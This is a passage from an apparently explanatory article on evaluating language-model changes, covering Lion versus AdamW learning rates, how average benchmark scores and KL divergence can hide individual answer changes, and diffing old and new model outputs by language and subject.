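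An independent comparison of Lion and AdamW would be unfair to at least one of them if it used the same learning rate for both. Lion usually needs a learning rate several times smaller than AdamW's, and often ten times smaller in the researchers' own examples. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that automatically discovered ones need especially careful validation across model sizes and training methods. It raises this concern about Lion but doesn't settle it with new measurements.

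### Changes hidden by averages

Most of these checks measure averages, which can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Nemotron-51B scored 80.20% on MMLU, compared with 81.66% for its parent model. That 1.46-point drop could mean that 1.46% of answers went from right to wrong and none improved, or that 6% went from right to wrong and 4.54% went from wrong to right. A company with a product built on the original model would probably notice the second case much more.

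An average can also hide severe damage to a small share of inputs, as with Claude's routing fault. Suppose a language accounts for one token in 10,000 in the test data, and the KL divergence on those tokens rises by 5, a drastic change. The overall average would rise by only 0.0005, far below Nemotron-51B's 0.08. Removing experts is especially risky because an expert that matters mainly for that language would appear almost useless in the average.

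Some behaviour may go untested. Liquid AI's list of the areas its evaluations cover includes knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, tool use, long texts and several languages, but not whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A company would need to test refusals separately after the final stage of training, since later training can change them too.

A team can look for hidden changes by giving the old and new models the same inputs and counting how often their answers differ, with separate counts for each language, subject and type of request. People can then read the largest differences and decide which answer is better. For models trained from scratch, the team also needs to know how often two copies of the old design disagree when trained from different seeds. If those copies disagree on 8% of questions, a new architecture that disagrees with them on 8% may have changed very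 little, but a 20% rate in one language would be a good reason to investigate before release.
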